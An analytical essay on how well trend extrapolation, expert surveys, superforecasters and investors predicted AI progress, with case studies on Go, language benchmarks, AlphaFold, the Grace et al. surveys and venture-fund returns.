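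In a discussion of AI forecasting with Cotra and Yudkowsky, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano estimated that the version that beat Fan was four to five stones stronger than the best programs of 2012. He attributed one of those stones to extra computing power during play. That leaves three to four stones in nearly four years, which is the old rate of progress.

The match against Lee was also close to the trend. The computer-go.info chart treats the highest professional rank as equal to an amateur 9 dan. A program that was 6 dan in March 2012 and gained a stone a year would have reached 9 dan in March 2015, a year before the match.

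Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects AI progress to come in sudden jumps, objected that going from a 5-dan amateur to a top professional in four years was an enormous leap. He suspected that someone had chosen stones as the unit in hindsight because they make the leap look small. Christiano replied that he used "stone" to mean a fixed difference of 230 Elo points, and that the chart of earlier progress dated from before AlphaGo. His reply answers the charge of hindsight but doesn't settle how many stones separate a strong amateur from Lee Sedol, and the chart's conversion is only a convention.

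The jump is easier to see a year and a half later. Christiano put AlphaGo Zero about 3,200 points above the programs of 2012. At the earlier pace of 200 points a year, that is 16 years of progress in five, which puts it 11 years ahead of the trend. He subtracted at least two years for hardware and some more for rating inflation from self-play, which left seven to nine, but his final best guess was about ten. Someone who had correctly forecast the date of the win would still have badly underestimated how strong Go programs would be soon afterwards.

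Outsiders could have had about a year's warning. Programmers began trying deep neural networks in late 2014, and a Facebook program with a team of one or two people then improved by two to three dan in a few months. A chart that separated hardware from software would also have helped, since the existing one mixed events on two-core laptops with AlphaGo's cluster. The day before the match with Lee, Brundage published a forecast that considered hardware separately. He extended DeepMind's figures from two seconds of thinking per move to about five minutes, and found that extra computing alone might bring AlphaGo to Lee's level. He could only do this because DeepMind had published those figures in January. Until then, nobody outside the company knew it had put 15 to 20 people on a problem that teams of one or two usually worked on.

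### The Penn Treebank, SWAG and BERT

The nearest thing to a long record of progress in language comes from the Penn Treebank, a collection of newspaper text on which researchers compared models that predict the next word. In 2014, a good recurrent network, a design that reads one word at a time, had a perplexity of 78.4. By August 2017, a better-tuned one had reached 57.3. The corresponding losses are 4.36 and 4.05, a fall of about 0.1 a year.

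The Transformer's effect is hard to see in this chart. Scores had been improving steadily since at least 2014, and the pace hardly changed when researchers published the first Transformer language models. Progress may have sped up a little after 2017.

The smooth line says little about the Transformer's importance, because recurrent networks were still setting the records.

 

In November 2017 a recurrent network reached a perplexity of 54.4. A Transformer trained on the same text more than a year later scored 54.5. That text has only about a million words, and the Transformer's great advantage is how much it can learn from far more text.

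That advantage became visible once developers tested models trained on other text. GPT-2 scored 35.8 on the Penn Treebank in February 2019, and GPT-3 scored 20.5 in 2020. From late 2017 to mid-2020 the loss fell by about 0.4 a year, four times the earlier rate. The comparison is uneven because the GPT models were trained on far more text than the older systems, but the older designs could not have benefited as much from that text.

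A record can stay smooth through an event like this because it follows the best method at each moment. When a new method overtakes an old one, the two have the same score, so the record changes slope without jumping. Suppose the old method lowers the loss by 0.1 a year and the new one by 0.4. Three months after they cross, the record is 0.075 below the old trend, a difference in perplexity of about 7%, which is easy to mistake for ordinary variation between papers.

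Penn Treebank scores also didn't reflect the other big change of 2018, pretraining, because perplexity doesn't measure whether a network can be reused for other tasks.

It is harder to tell what informed people expected of language systems, because few of them gave dates. Grace's review quotes the computer scientist Ernest Davis, who had the impression in about 2013 that language systems tended to level off well below human ability and then improve extremely slowly. It also cites the speech researcher Roger Moore, who thought the error rate for transcribing conversation was approaching a floor of 20–50%. Five years later, Microsoft and IBM came close to human accuracy on recorded telephone calls.

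The SWAG benchmark shows how quickly such impressions could go out of date. Rowan Zellers and colleagues at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI published it in August 2018. Each of its 113,000 questions describes a moment in a video and offers four sentences that might come next. A program wrote the wrong endings, and the researchers kept the ones their models failed to identify as wrong. People got 88% of the questions right, the best system tested got 59.2%, and random guessing would get 25%.

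In October, Google's BERT scored 86.3% on SWAG, closing 94% of the gap between the best earlier system and people in about eight weeks. SWAG was new, so there were no past scores from which to project a trend. But OpenAI had released GPT in June, two months before SWAG came out, and GPT later scored 78.0% on it. Testing GPT when SWAG was published would have shown that the benchmark was much easier than it looked.

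BERT's score also overstated its ability. In 2019 the same researchers hid the description of the scene and found that BERT still picked the right ending about 75% of the time, presumably because the machine-written endings had a recognisable style. They built a harder version, HellaSwag, on which BERT scored 47% and people about 95%. GPT-4 nearly matched people on it in 2023. Machines therefore reached roughly human level at this task in either 2018 or 2023, depending on the version of the test.

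### CASP and AlphaFold

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. CASP, a contest held every two years since 1994, tests how well researchers can predict a protein's shape from its amino acid sequence. The organisers use proteins whose shapes laboratories have worked out but not yet made public, so nobody can look up the answers.

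The main score, GDT_TS, runs from 0 to 100 and is roughly the percentage of the protein that a prediction gets right. A random prediction scores about 20, one with roughly the right overall shape scores about 50, and one with nearly all the details right scores more than 90.

On the hardest proteins, those unlike any with a known structure, there was almost no progress for about ten years before 2012. Progress then picked up in 2014 and 2016. The new methods compared the sequences of many related proteins to guess which pairs of amino acids touch in the folded protein. This works because when two amino acids touch, a mutation in one often goes with a mutation in the other.

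At the December 2018 contest, DeepMind's AlphaFold won on these hardest proteins by an unusual margin. Mohammed AlQuraishi, a biologist who had also entered, called the result "two CASPs in one" in his blog post *AlphaFold @ CASP13* and estimated it at about 1.8 times the progress of a typical recent round. By that estimate, AlphaFold was less than two years ahead of the trend. The second-best group had improved by almost exactly the usual amount. AlQuraishi attributed half of AlphaFold's gain to good engineering and half to simple ideas, one of which another researcher, Jinbo Xu, had published independently a few weeks earlier.

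AlQuraishi wrote that if the steeper trend continued, the average score would reach about 85 in four years, and one could call the overall shape solved. He added that there was no real reason to believe the trend would continue without new ideas. *AlphaFold at CASP13* (AlQuraishi, 2019), the journal version, gives about five years instead. He privately expected the fine details to take until the late 2020s.

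AlphaFold 2 competed in the next contest, in 2020, and achieved a median score of 92.4. In *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14*, AlQuraishi recalls hearing in advance that DeepMind would declare the problem solved, and assuming this meant a score of about 80. AlphaFold 2 gave the best prediction for 88 of 97 targets. The organisers checked whether that year's proteins were unusually easy and found them harder than those in the previous few contests. Demis Hassabis and John Jumper of DeepMind shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for the work.

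AlphaFold 2 beat AlQuraishi's forecast for overall shape by two to four years and his forecast for the fine details by most of a decade. The median of 92.4 covers all the proteins, but his forecast of 85 for overall shape was for the hardest ones, on which DeepMind reported a median of 87. His expectations fitted the rest of the field rather well. He had predicted a typical error of 4 ångströms (ten-billionths of a metre) by 2022. AlphaFold 2's was 1.6 in 2020, while the second-best group that year was about on course for his prediction.

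One measurement did improve early: the share of the most confidently predicted contacts that were correct. According to *Critical Assessment of Methods of Protein Structure Prediction (CASP)* (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2019), the organisers' report on the 2018 contest, this share had stayed at little more than 20% for many years before reaching 47% in 2016 and 70% in 2018. Predicted contacts are used to build the final structure, so the 2016 jump was a sign, two years before AlphaFold, that better structures might follow.

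No one could have predicted AlphaFold 2 from the earlier trend. It abandoned the standard practice of summarizing related protein sequences as a table of which pairs of positions vary together. Its network works on the sequences themselves and repeatedly computes which ones to weight most heavily, using the same kind of attention mechanism as the Transformer. The Transformer design, which had barely appeared on the Penn Treebank chart, thus helped make forecasts wrong in protein structure prediction.

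AlQuraishi explains his mistake by distinguishing engineering problems from scientific ones. In an engineering problem, experts know what a solution requires, even if the work is long. In a scientific problem, nobody knows the route, and finding it may take a year or a century. He thought that predicting protein structure had been a scientific problem until AlphaFold 2 and was mostly an engineering problem afterwards.

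### Which trends gave the date

Extending a trend gave roughly the right date in chess and Go. In both games, human champions and programs could be rated on the same scale, and the ratings measured what people cared about, which was winning games. Even so, Yamashita's forecast for Go was within a year partly because two surprises cancelled out. He did not foresee that progress would slow after 2012, or that DeepMind would then spend so much on the problem.

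In protein structure prediction, the trend was misleading. A forecaster in 2012 would have extended a flat line and missed the progress that followed. A forecaster in 2018 had only three or four contests that showed real progress to go on. AlQuraishi read them carefully and was right about nearly every group except the one that made the breakthrough. In language, the problem was the measure. The Penn Treebank record was accurate but gave no sign of what the Transformer would make possible.

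Prominent experts expected breakthroughs in Go and protein structure to take much longer than they did. This doesn't show that experts are usually too pessimistic, because famous breakthroughs are a biased sample. If experts put 100 problems ten years away, and the true waits are spread evenly on both sides of ten years, anyone who looks back after five years will find that the experts were too pessimistic about every problem solved so far, because the problems that take longer than expected are still unsolved. A list of breakthroughs that surprised people similarly leaves out driverless cars, which would have been on a 2016 list of expected breakthroughs.

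Fame also depends on who makes the advance. AlQuraishi points out that the improvement in CASP scores between 2014 and 2016 was about as large as AlphaFold's in 2018, but it came from academic groups and made few if any headlines. AI Impacts' broader search for jumps had a similar bias.

The forecasts that people remember are a biased sample too. Writers repeated Coulom's forecast of ten years because AlphaGo made it look foolish, while Bowling's forecast of five years or less attracted little notice. Defenders of trend extrapolation can be just as selective if they cite Yamashita's forecast of 2015 and leave out Hearn's of 2040. CASP tracked many quantities, and in 2016 nobody could be sure which of them to watch, even though the precision of contact predictions looks like an excellent early warning today. A fairer test would fix the list of tasks in advance, collect a date for each, and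 count the tasks that machines still cannot do along with those they can.

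## What AI researchers predicted, and how it turned out

In May 2016, two months after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues began asking machine learning researchers when AI would reach 32 milestones, from folding laundry to writing a bestseller. They reported the results in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). The journal version appeared in 2018, and the survey is probably the best record of what the field expected at the time.

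The surveyors contacted 1,634 people who had published at two leading conferences in 2015, and 352 of them (21%) replied. They kept the survey to 12 minutes and did not mention its subject in the invitation, to avoid attracting only people with strong views. They also looked up a random sample of those who had not replied. The two groups came from similar regions, but those who replied had spent less time in the field (8.6 years on average, against 11.1).

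The most general question was about "high-level machine intelligence", the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Each researcher gave three years, each paired with a probability that machines would reach this point by then. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's answers, then averaged the curves. The average probability reached 10% in 2025, nine years after the survey, and 50% in 2061, 45 years after it. It reached 50% after 30 years among researchers with first degrees from Asia, and after 74 years among those with first degrees from North America. Senior and highly cited researchers gave about the same dates as everyone else.

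### Five milestones, ten years later

The researchers expected AI to reach 20 of the 32 milestones within ten years. Here are five of the 32, with the year in which the averaged curve reached 50%.

| Milestone | Predicted | What happened | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series of Poker | 2020 | The program Pluribus beat top professionals in 2019 | On time |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a typical clothing shop worker | 2022 | Still out of reach in mid-2023 | Late |
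| Write a history essay that would get high grades at school | 2026 | ChatGPT, late 2022 | About 3 years early |
| Match the best students in the Putnam, an American university mathematics contest | 2050 | AI was solving open research problems by 2026 | At least 24 years early |
| Routinely prove theorems that top journals would publish | 2059 | Hundreds of open problems solved in October 2026 | About 33 years early, for the proofs |

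Three milestones came early, one on time and one late. OpenAI's model only partly meets the milestone in the last row. That milestone also requires the system to think of the theorems itself, and the model worked on problems that people had chosen. Laundry counts as late even if a robot has mastered it since 2023.

Five tasks are a small sample. Scott Alexander graded the whole list in *Through a Glass Darkly* (June 2023) and found that six milestones had come earlier than predicted and six later. He called the experts' overall record "just right".

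That verdict depends on which predicted dates one uses. Alexander seems to have used only the answers of researchers whom Grace and colleagues asked for a year, leaving out those asked for a probability. The year answers alone give 2023 for the school essay, which would be exactly right, while the combined answers give 2026. Alexander's tables consistently list nine of the milestones as reached by mid-2023. By the combined dates, at least six of the nine came early, and poker and sorting long lists of numbers came roughly on time. Four other milestones were overdue.

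The overdue milestones were laundry, Angry Birds, StarCraft 2, and beating beginners at half of a set of Atari games after 20 minutes of practice. Three of these involve video games, and deep learning had just had its most famous success in games. The six milestones that arrived early all involved language or code. The researchers may have been extrapolating from whatever had impressed them most recently.

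The largest errors were in the forecasts for the two mathematics milestones. When Alexander wrote in 2023, those forecasts still looked like reasonable long-range guesses, and nobody could yet show they were wrong.

### How the wording changed the dates

Grace and colleagues also tested how firmly people held their views. They asked some researchers for the years by which an event would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of having happened, and asked others for the probability that it would happen within 10, 25 and 50 years. Both sets of answers are points on the same curve of probability over time, so they should match if the group has settled views.

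The researchers' forecasts differed with the wording of the question. Those asked to name years gave median waits about 29% shorter than those asked the other way (a regression on the logarithm of each person's median wait gives a coefficient of −0.34, and *e*^(−0.34) is 0.71). In the 2023 version of the survey, the median wait for machines that can do every task was 17 years with one wording and 34 with the other.

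A different change of wording had an even larger effect. Grace and colleagues asked some researchers when machines would be able to do all *occupations*, rather than all tasks, better and more cheaply than people. The 50% date moved from 45 years away to 122, even though a machine that can do every task can presumably do every job. North American researchers put the automation of their own job, AI research, about 124 years away, while others from the same region expected machines to be better at every task in 74.

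The questions also differed in other ways. People who got the occupations version had first considered several jobs, such as surgeon and lorry driver, and only the tasks version told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Thinking about a surgeon's work may bring to mind difficulties that the phrase "all tasks" does not. Even so, a difference of 77 years is hard to explain if respondents had a worked-out model of how AI would progress. Alexander's explanation is that most of them had never considered the question in those terms and formed an opinion on the spot.

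The wording matters less for the near-term milestones, where researchers had some experience to draw on. For the distant ones, a reader in 2018 could find both 2061 and 2138 in the same paper, depending on the wording. The gap between those dates is a useful minimum for the uncertainty.

### The surveys of 2022 and 2023

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports the next two rounds of the survey. The date it gives for all occupations from the 2016 survey is two years earlier than the original paper implies.

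| Survey | Replies | All tasks, 10% chance | All tasks, 50% chance | All occupations, 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2025 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2029 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2027 | 2047 | 2116 |

Researchers' main forecast date moved by one year in the six years that included GPT-3 and AlphaFold 2, then by 13 years in the roughly 15 months that included ChatGPT. Public recognition of a breakthrough seems to have changed researchers' minds more than its discovery or demonstration did.

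The researchers' forecasts in the 2022 round were poor. They gave future dates for milestones that AI had already reached. For example, they expected a program to be good enough to win the World Series of Poker in 2027, eight years after Pluribus. Some may have suspected a trick question, but the researchers did no better on milestones that AI had not yet reached. They put five of these four to ten years away, and Alexander's judges credited ChatGPT with all five within four months of the survey's close. The order in which the researchers expected AI to master tasks had a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.2 with the actual order.

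Alexander suspects that people choose a wait that sounds right for a problem's difficulty and give the same answer whenever they are asked. If they did only that, every predicted date would have moved six years later between 2016 and 2022. Real forecasts would not have moved unless something surprising had happened. The median shift was three years.

AI Impacts ran a fourth survey in 2024, but its *FAQ* of October 2025 still described the results as "coming soon". In April 2026, Sarma and colleagues still cited the 2023 survey's date of 2047.

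A newer source is a standing panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that studies prediction. Its members spend a median of 44 minutes on each survey, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). In the April and May 2026 round, described in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median forecast year is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065.

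Because 2050 is a conditional date, the date for an overall chance of 50% is later. An overall chance of 50% requires a conditional chance of 0.5/0.8, or 62.5%, and halfway between the dates for 50% and 75% is about 2057. That is a decade later than the 2023 survey's figure, even though the panel's definition leaves out physical work. Waiting for a majority of experts to agree presumably adds some years, and the two groups are different people.

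The panel also forecast the length of the longest software task that AI would complete 80% of the time by the end of 2026. The median forecast was 3.4 hours, compared with an actual level of 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. On 8 May, with the survey still open, METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview. On a logarithmic scale, the increase from 1.5 hours was almost nine tenths of the growth the experts had expected by December.

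### Forecasters from outside the field

AI researchers are not trained forecasters, but even skilled forecasters have underestimated AI progress. In 2021, the machine learning professor Jacob Steinhardt organised a contest for superforecasters, people with a record of unusual accuracy in forecasting tournaments. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), they predicted that by June 2022 the best model would score 12.7% on MATH, a benchmark of competition mathematics problems, and many thought anything above 20% extremely unlikely. Google's Minerva model scored 50.3%.

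The Forecasting Research Institute ran a larger tournament in 2022, with 169 superforecasters and specialists in subjects such as AI, climate and nuclear weapons. By 2025, the answers to 38 of its 172 questions were known. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* lists the probability each group had given to the AI results that occurred.

| Result | Superforecasters | Specialists |
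|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (multiple-choice questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups expected slower progress than occurred, and the superforecasters were further off on every question. This may be because many of them start from how often similar things have happened before, which works well in politics but badly when the rate is changing. By the spring of 2026, however, they expected AGI sooner than the experts on the institute's panel did, with a median date of 2047 compared with the experts' 2050.

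The same forecasters overestimated progress in green energy, so they were not simply pessimistic about technology. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and specialists expected $3.50. The actual price was $7.50.

Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and specialists were about equally accurate, and neither group's individual forecasters beat a simple rule that extended the current trend. The median of all the forecasts was much more accurate, but the institute found no evidence that it beat the rule. This fits what Farmer and Lafond found for technology costs, although the institute warns that the rule benefited from questions about things that change slowly or rarely happen. Accuracy on these questions had almost no correlation with people's views on long-term risks, so a good short-term record is little help in deciding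 whose long-term forecasts to trust.

Forecasts have been more accurate when the question was narrow and the time frame was short. After the miss on MATH, Steinhardt published his own forecasts for 2023, and that year's MATH score of 69.6% fell at the 41st percentile of his range, close to the middle. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that the median forecast was mostly accurate for five benchmarks related to AI research. In these cases, forecasters were extrapolating from existing scores.

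### Shane Legg's forecast for 2028

Few individual forecasts made before 2018 have held up as well as that of Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind in 2010. AIgazine's *AGI probability forecast from 2009 points to 2028 timeline* describes the probability curve Legg drew for the arrival of human-level AI. Legg stood by it in a 2011 blog post quoted in Moomoo's *AGI coming to humanity in 2028*. The curve was log-normal, with a long tail of late dates, so the most likely year, 2025, was earlier than the average, 2028. If the wait is counted from 2009, the median is about 2027.

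Legg has traced the forecast to a book by the futurist Ray Kurzweil, which he read in about 2001. It persuaded him that computing power and the amount of available data would both grow exponentially for decades. A method that improves with more computing and data would then become more valuable every year, so more people would look for one, and Legg thought they would probably succeed. He expected that during the 2020s machines would be able to learn from more data than a person encounters in a lifetime.

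Legg's argument does not require knowing what the method will be. In the terms used earlier for simultaneous discoveries, he was betting that exponential growth in the inputs would keep raising the hazard rate. The more common hardware argument starts from the brain's computing power, as Carey's did. Luke Muehlhauser, who reviewed AI forecasts for the Open Philanthropy Project in 2016, gave such arguments very little weight. He pointed out that computers had probably matched a honeybee's brain in computing power for quite a while, but nobody could build a tiny robot that found its own energy and helped build a home in the wild. He also doubted that the agreement between hardware forecasts and expert opinion meant much, since many experts had read Kurzweil. Asked what people knew about the timing, he answered "Very little", and his own 70% range ran from 10 to 120 years.

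Legg's 2009 forecast of "human-level AI" is still open. In an interview reported in The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"*, he gave even odds that minimal AGI, an agent that can do the mental work most people typically do, would arrive by 2028. "Full" AGI, which could also develop new scientific theories or compose symphonies, would follow three to six years later. If minimal AGI arrives on time, the 2009 forecast could be right, or several years too early if "human-level" means full AGI.

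Many people published dates, so Legg deserves more credit for his reasoning than for his date. He identified two inputs that did keep growing and explained why they would matter. But the same reasoning could have supported a date of 2020 or 2040.

### Nicholas Carlini's retrospective

Legg made his forecast before he had seen any large language models, but Nicholas Carlini, a computer security researcher, misjudged them even though he studied them closely. In *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"* (2025), Carlini reviewed talks he gave between about 2018 and 2021 and found that he had been "clearly and obviously wrong". He had thought language models were toys, perhaps useful for single tasks such as translation, and still thought so after GPT-2, GPT-3 and PaLM.

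Around 2021 he thought that a model trained to predict the next word could not stay coherent for more than a few paragraphs, and he was fairly certain that it would not form any internal picture of the world. Like the critics who predicted a slowdown in 2018, he was making claims about what a method could never do. Estimating a date would not have helped him, because he did not expect the method to gain these abilities at all.

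Carlini now recommends that people write down in advance which AI ability would change their minds. In March 2025 he offered some candidates. The last barrier he could think of was producing new knowledge, which he admitted was hard to define. The mathematical proofs of 2026 meet most definitions of it. He also recommended very wide error bars, and thought it possible that AGI would arrive within three years or that progress would plateau for five years.

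### Too slow, or too unsure to say?

A median can make a group sound much surer than it is, so these forecasts may not show that experts were too slow. Suppose half of a group is certain that an event will come in 2030 and the other half is certain of 2100. The average of their curves jumps to 50% in 2030 and stays there until 2100, so any year in between is a valid median, including 2065, which nobody believes in. Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that fitting a curve to each answer and combining the curves both require judgement.

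The researchers surveyed in 2016 were very unsure as a group. They gave a 10% chance that machines would be able to do every task by 2025, so they had not ruled out fast progress. Their ranges for the milestones were also wide. In Alexander's review, the only result by mid-2023 that fell outside these ranges was Angry Birds, where the researchers had expected faster progress.

The forecasts in the 2022 survey were too late, even allowing for the uncertainty the researchers expressed. If their probabilities had been accurate, about three of the 32 milestones would have been reached before the dates to which they gave a 10% chance. Alexander counted eight by June 2023, less than a year after the survey closed, and more could still follow. At least half of the eight came from a single product, ChatGPT, so this is closer to one large surprise than to eight separate ones. But the researchers'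 ranges should have allowed for a surprise of that kind, and the forecasts in the tournament held the same year had the same fault.

It is fair to say that researchers underestimated the speed of progress in language and mathematics, particularly from 2022 on, but not in laundry or several games. Their forecast for all tasks is still hard to judge because the date has not arrived. Someone planning in 2018 would have learned more from the survey's 10% date and the gap between the answers to its two wordings than from the 2061 date.

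*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* attributes about half of the variation in its forecasts to each expert's own uncertainty and half to disagreement between experts. In 2025 the panel considered whether AI would, by 2040, solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous mathematical problems that each carry a $1 million prize. Sarma and colleagues report that a quarter of the experts put the chance at 81% or more and another quarter at 30% or less. The Riemann hypothesis, one of the seven, was proved the following year.

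## How investors acted on a trend without knowing the date

Getting a date wrong by ten years does a researcher little harm, but it matters to an investor, who has to put money in on one date and take it out by another. Several people with a lot of money to invest in 2018 believed that AI was improving exponentially, and court cases have since made some of their private reasoning public.

### Sam Altman's exponential argument

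In 2017 Sam Altman was president of Y Combinator, which invests small sums in very young companies, and co-chairman of OpenAI. That December he argued in *The Merge* that machines would probably merge with people or surpass them sooner than most people thought. He wrote that hardware was improving exponentially, that the number of smart people working on AI was also growing exponentially, and that "double exponential functions get away from you fast."

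Strictly, two exponentials multiplied together make only one faster exponential. If hardware doubles every *a* years and the number of researchers every *b* years, then

2^(*t*/*a*) × 2^(*t*/*b*) = 2^(*t* × (1/*a* + 1/*b*))

If one quantity doubles every two years and another every three, their product doubles every 1.2 years. (Mathematicians reserve the term "double exponential" for functions like 2^(2^*t*), whose doubling time keeps shrinking.) This faster growth is a reason to expect AI breakthroughs sooner, but it doesn't determine a date, and Altman didn't give one. He reported only that most guesses in Silicon Valley fell between 2025 and 2075.

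On 11 August 2017, an OpenAI program beat the world's best players at the one-against-one version of Dota 2. In a talk at Google the following week, transcribed by The Singju Post, Altman said that when the project began early that year, he had not expected it to succeed in 2017 and had not been sure about 2018 either.

By June the researchers had a better idea of the timing. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, wrote in an email on 12 June that they would solve this version of the game in one month, and they took two. OpenAI (2024) published the email, along with many others, while Elon Musk, another co-founder, was suing it.

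Sutskever's predictions were much worse over longer periods. In a July 2017 email, he wrote that within three years robotics should be completely solved, AI should prove a long-standing unproven theorem and consistently win programming competitions, and there should be convincing chatbots. None of this had happened by July 2020. The chatbots came a little over two years late, and the theorem about six years late. He also wrote that OpenAI would have to increase its hardware spending exponentially every year, which was right.

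In February 2020 Altman, by then OpenAI's chief executive, said in Rescale's *Fireside Chat with Sam Altman* that progress would "squiggle around the exponential curve", with low stretches of months or years when people would announce an AI winter. He found it odd that most people expect a steep curve to continue for a few more months and then go flat. But during a low stretch that lasts for years, an investor can't tell whether the trend has ended until the money has run out.

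Altman also said that the compute behind the biggest models had grown about eightfold a year for eight years and would do so for about five more. Growth since 2020 has been closer to fivefold a year. Over five years, eightfold growth multiplies compute by about 33,000 and fivefold growth by about 3,100, so his forecast was about ten times too high. His short-range forecast was very good. Asked what might be remarkable in the next year or two, he picked systems that learn from huge amounts of unlabelled data. He ran OpenAI, which was building GPT-3 at the time and published it less than four months later.

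In Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Altman on Loving Community, Hating Coworking, and the Hunt for Talent* (2019), Altman told the economist Tyler Cowen that the most likely misconception about venture capitalists is that they are visionaries who know what is going to happen. He thought the great ones find talented and original people, back them, and trust them to drift towards the right ideas.

Cowen asked whether that would still work if no new wave of fast-growing businesses came along. Altman agreed that venture capital depends on such waves and that technology was in a lull. He was certain that the biggest wave yet would follow, though he didn't say when, and he called pessimism the most expensive mistake in investing.

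### The State of AI predictions

Two London investors did put dates on their forecasts. In *State of AI* (June 2018), Benaich and Hogarth set out to capture "the exponential progress in AI", reproduced OpenAI's chart of training compute, and ended with eight predictions for the next twelve months. State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) lists the grades they later gave themselves.

| Prediction for the year to June 2019 | Grade |
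|---|---|
| A laboratory in China makes a significant research breakthrough | Hit |
| DeepMind has a breakthrough in the video game StarCraft | Hit |
| A major research institution stops publishing key work because of geopolitical concerns | Hit |
| Deep learning still dominates, without major alternatives | Partial |
| The first drug discovered with machine learning gets positive trial results | Miss |
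| American and Chinese technology companies buy European machine learning companies for over $5 billion in total | Miss |
| The government of a developed country blocks an American or Chinese takeover of a leading machine learning company | Miss |
| Access to Taiwanese and South Korean chipmakers becomes an explicit part of the US–China trade war | Miss |

The StarCraft forecast was a clear success, since DeepMind's AlphaStar beat one of the world's strongest players 5–0. Counting the other two forecasts as hits is more generous. The evidence for a Chinese breakthrough includes winning a contest at a conference held in the same month as the forecast. The evidence for an institution "going dark" includes OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-2, but Altman said in his 2020 talk that the reason was that people still trust text and needed time to adapt, which has little to do with geopolitics.

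At least two of the missed predictions came true later. In May 2020, eleven months after the deadline, the US government barred chipmakers anywhere from using American equipment to make chips for the Chinese company Huawei without a licence, which cut Huawei off from its Taiwanese supplier, TSMC. The drug prediction came true more than five years after the deadline. In November 2024, Insilico Medicine reported that patients with a lung-scarring disease had gained lung capacity on the highest dose of a drug it had found with AI, while patients on a placebo had lost some. The trial had only 71 patients.

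Both forecasts still count as misses, and rightly, because each covered only one year. An investor who acted on the chip forecast and could wait an extra year would have been fine, but one who bought shares in drug discovery start-ups might well have needed the money back before 2024.

Up to 2026, *State of AI Report* had graded 69 of its predictions as 33 hits, 13 partials and 23 misses. Its hit rate was 48%, or 57% if a partial counts as half a hit. The corresponding rates for the first year were 38% and 44%. These rates are hard to interpret because the forecasters choose their own questions and attach no probabilities. In 2020 they predicted that Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, would not complete its purchase of the chip designer Arm within a year, which was a fairly safe bet. In 2021 they predicted that the Dutch chip equipment maker ASML would reach a market value of $500 billion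 within a year, but it was worth about $165 billion when they graded the prediction.

### What a late date costs a fund

Many venture funds have a life of about ten years, after which the investors expect their money back. Suppose a fund backs a company that will succeed only when some breakthrough happens, and that the breakthrough has the constant hazard rate described earlier, with a mean wait of *m* years. Then

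chance of success within ten years = 1 − *e*^(−10/*m*)

Even if a fund knows the mean wait, *m*, exactly, its chance of seeing the breakthrough is 86% if *m* is 5, 63% if *m* is 10, and 39% if *m* is 20.

A late success is also worth less. If the fund's investors require 30% a year, a payoff must be 1.3^*t* times the stake after *t* years. That is 3.7 times after five years and 13.8 times after ten. To see what both effects do together, let *λ* = 1/*m* be the hazard rate and *r* = ln 1.3, about 0.26, the required return in continuous form. On average the fund earns its 30% if success pays

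required multiple = (*λ* + *r*) / (*λ* × (1 − *e*^(−10(*λ* + *r*))))

| Mean wait | Chance of success within ten years | Multiple needed if the wait is exactly this long | Multiple needed if the wait is random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 86% | 3.7 | 2.3 |
| 10 years | 63% | 13.8 | 3.7 |
| 20 years | 39% | The fund has closed | 6.5 |

The figures in the last column are lower than one might expect, even though they allow for the chance of getting nothing. Uncertainty about the date doesn't by itself hurt the fund, because a random wait with a mean of ten years sometimes ends in the first year or two, and at 30% a year an early payoff is worth enough to make up for the late ones.

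A fund does worse if the breakthrough depends on a threshold that is still some way off. Suppose the breakthrough is impossible for the first five years, because nobody has enough compute, and then has a hazard rate of 0.2 a year. The mean wait is still ten years and the chance of success within the fund's life is still 63%. But no success can come in the first five years, so the multiple needed rises from 3.7 to 9.5. A fund in 2018 therefore needed to know whether AI had already passed the threshold for whatever it was backing, more than it needed the average wait.

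### SoftBank's Nvidia shares

SoftBank's *Consolidated Financial Report* (2019) records that the company's Vision Fund, a technology fund of nearly $100 billion, sold all its Nvidia shares in January 2019. The stake was worth $3.6 billion (Kelleher, *Softbank Sells Off Its $3.6B Stake in Nvidia, Mulls Raising More Capital*, 2019). By November 2025, the same shares would have been worth more than $150 billion, according to Fortune (2025), a 42-fold rise in just under seven years, or about 73% a year. A fund aiming for 30% a year over the same period would have needed only a sixfold rise.

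SoftBank had reasons to be nervous about its Nvidia holding, which lost ¥447 billion, a little over half of its value, in the last three months of 2018. SoftBank had partly protected itself with a collar, a pair of option contracts that limits both the loss and the gain on a share, and this returned ¥330 billion. CNN (2019) put the remaining loss at $1.1 billion for the quarter. In the previous quarter, when Nvidia's shares rose, the collar had offset ¥82 billion of a ¥132 billion gain, so while it lasted SoftBank would have missed much of any recovery.

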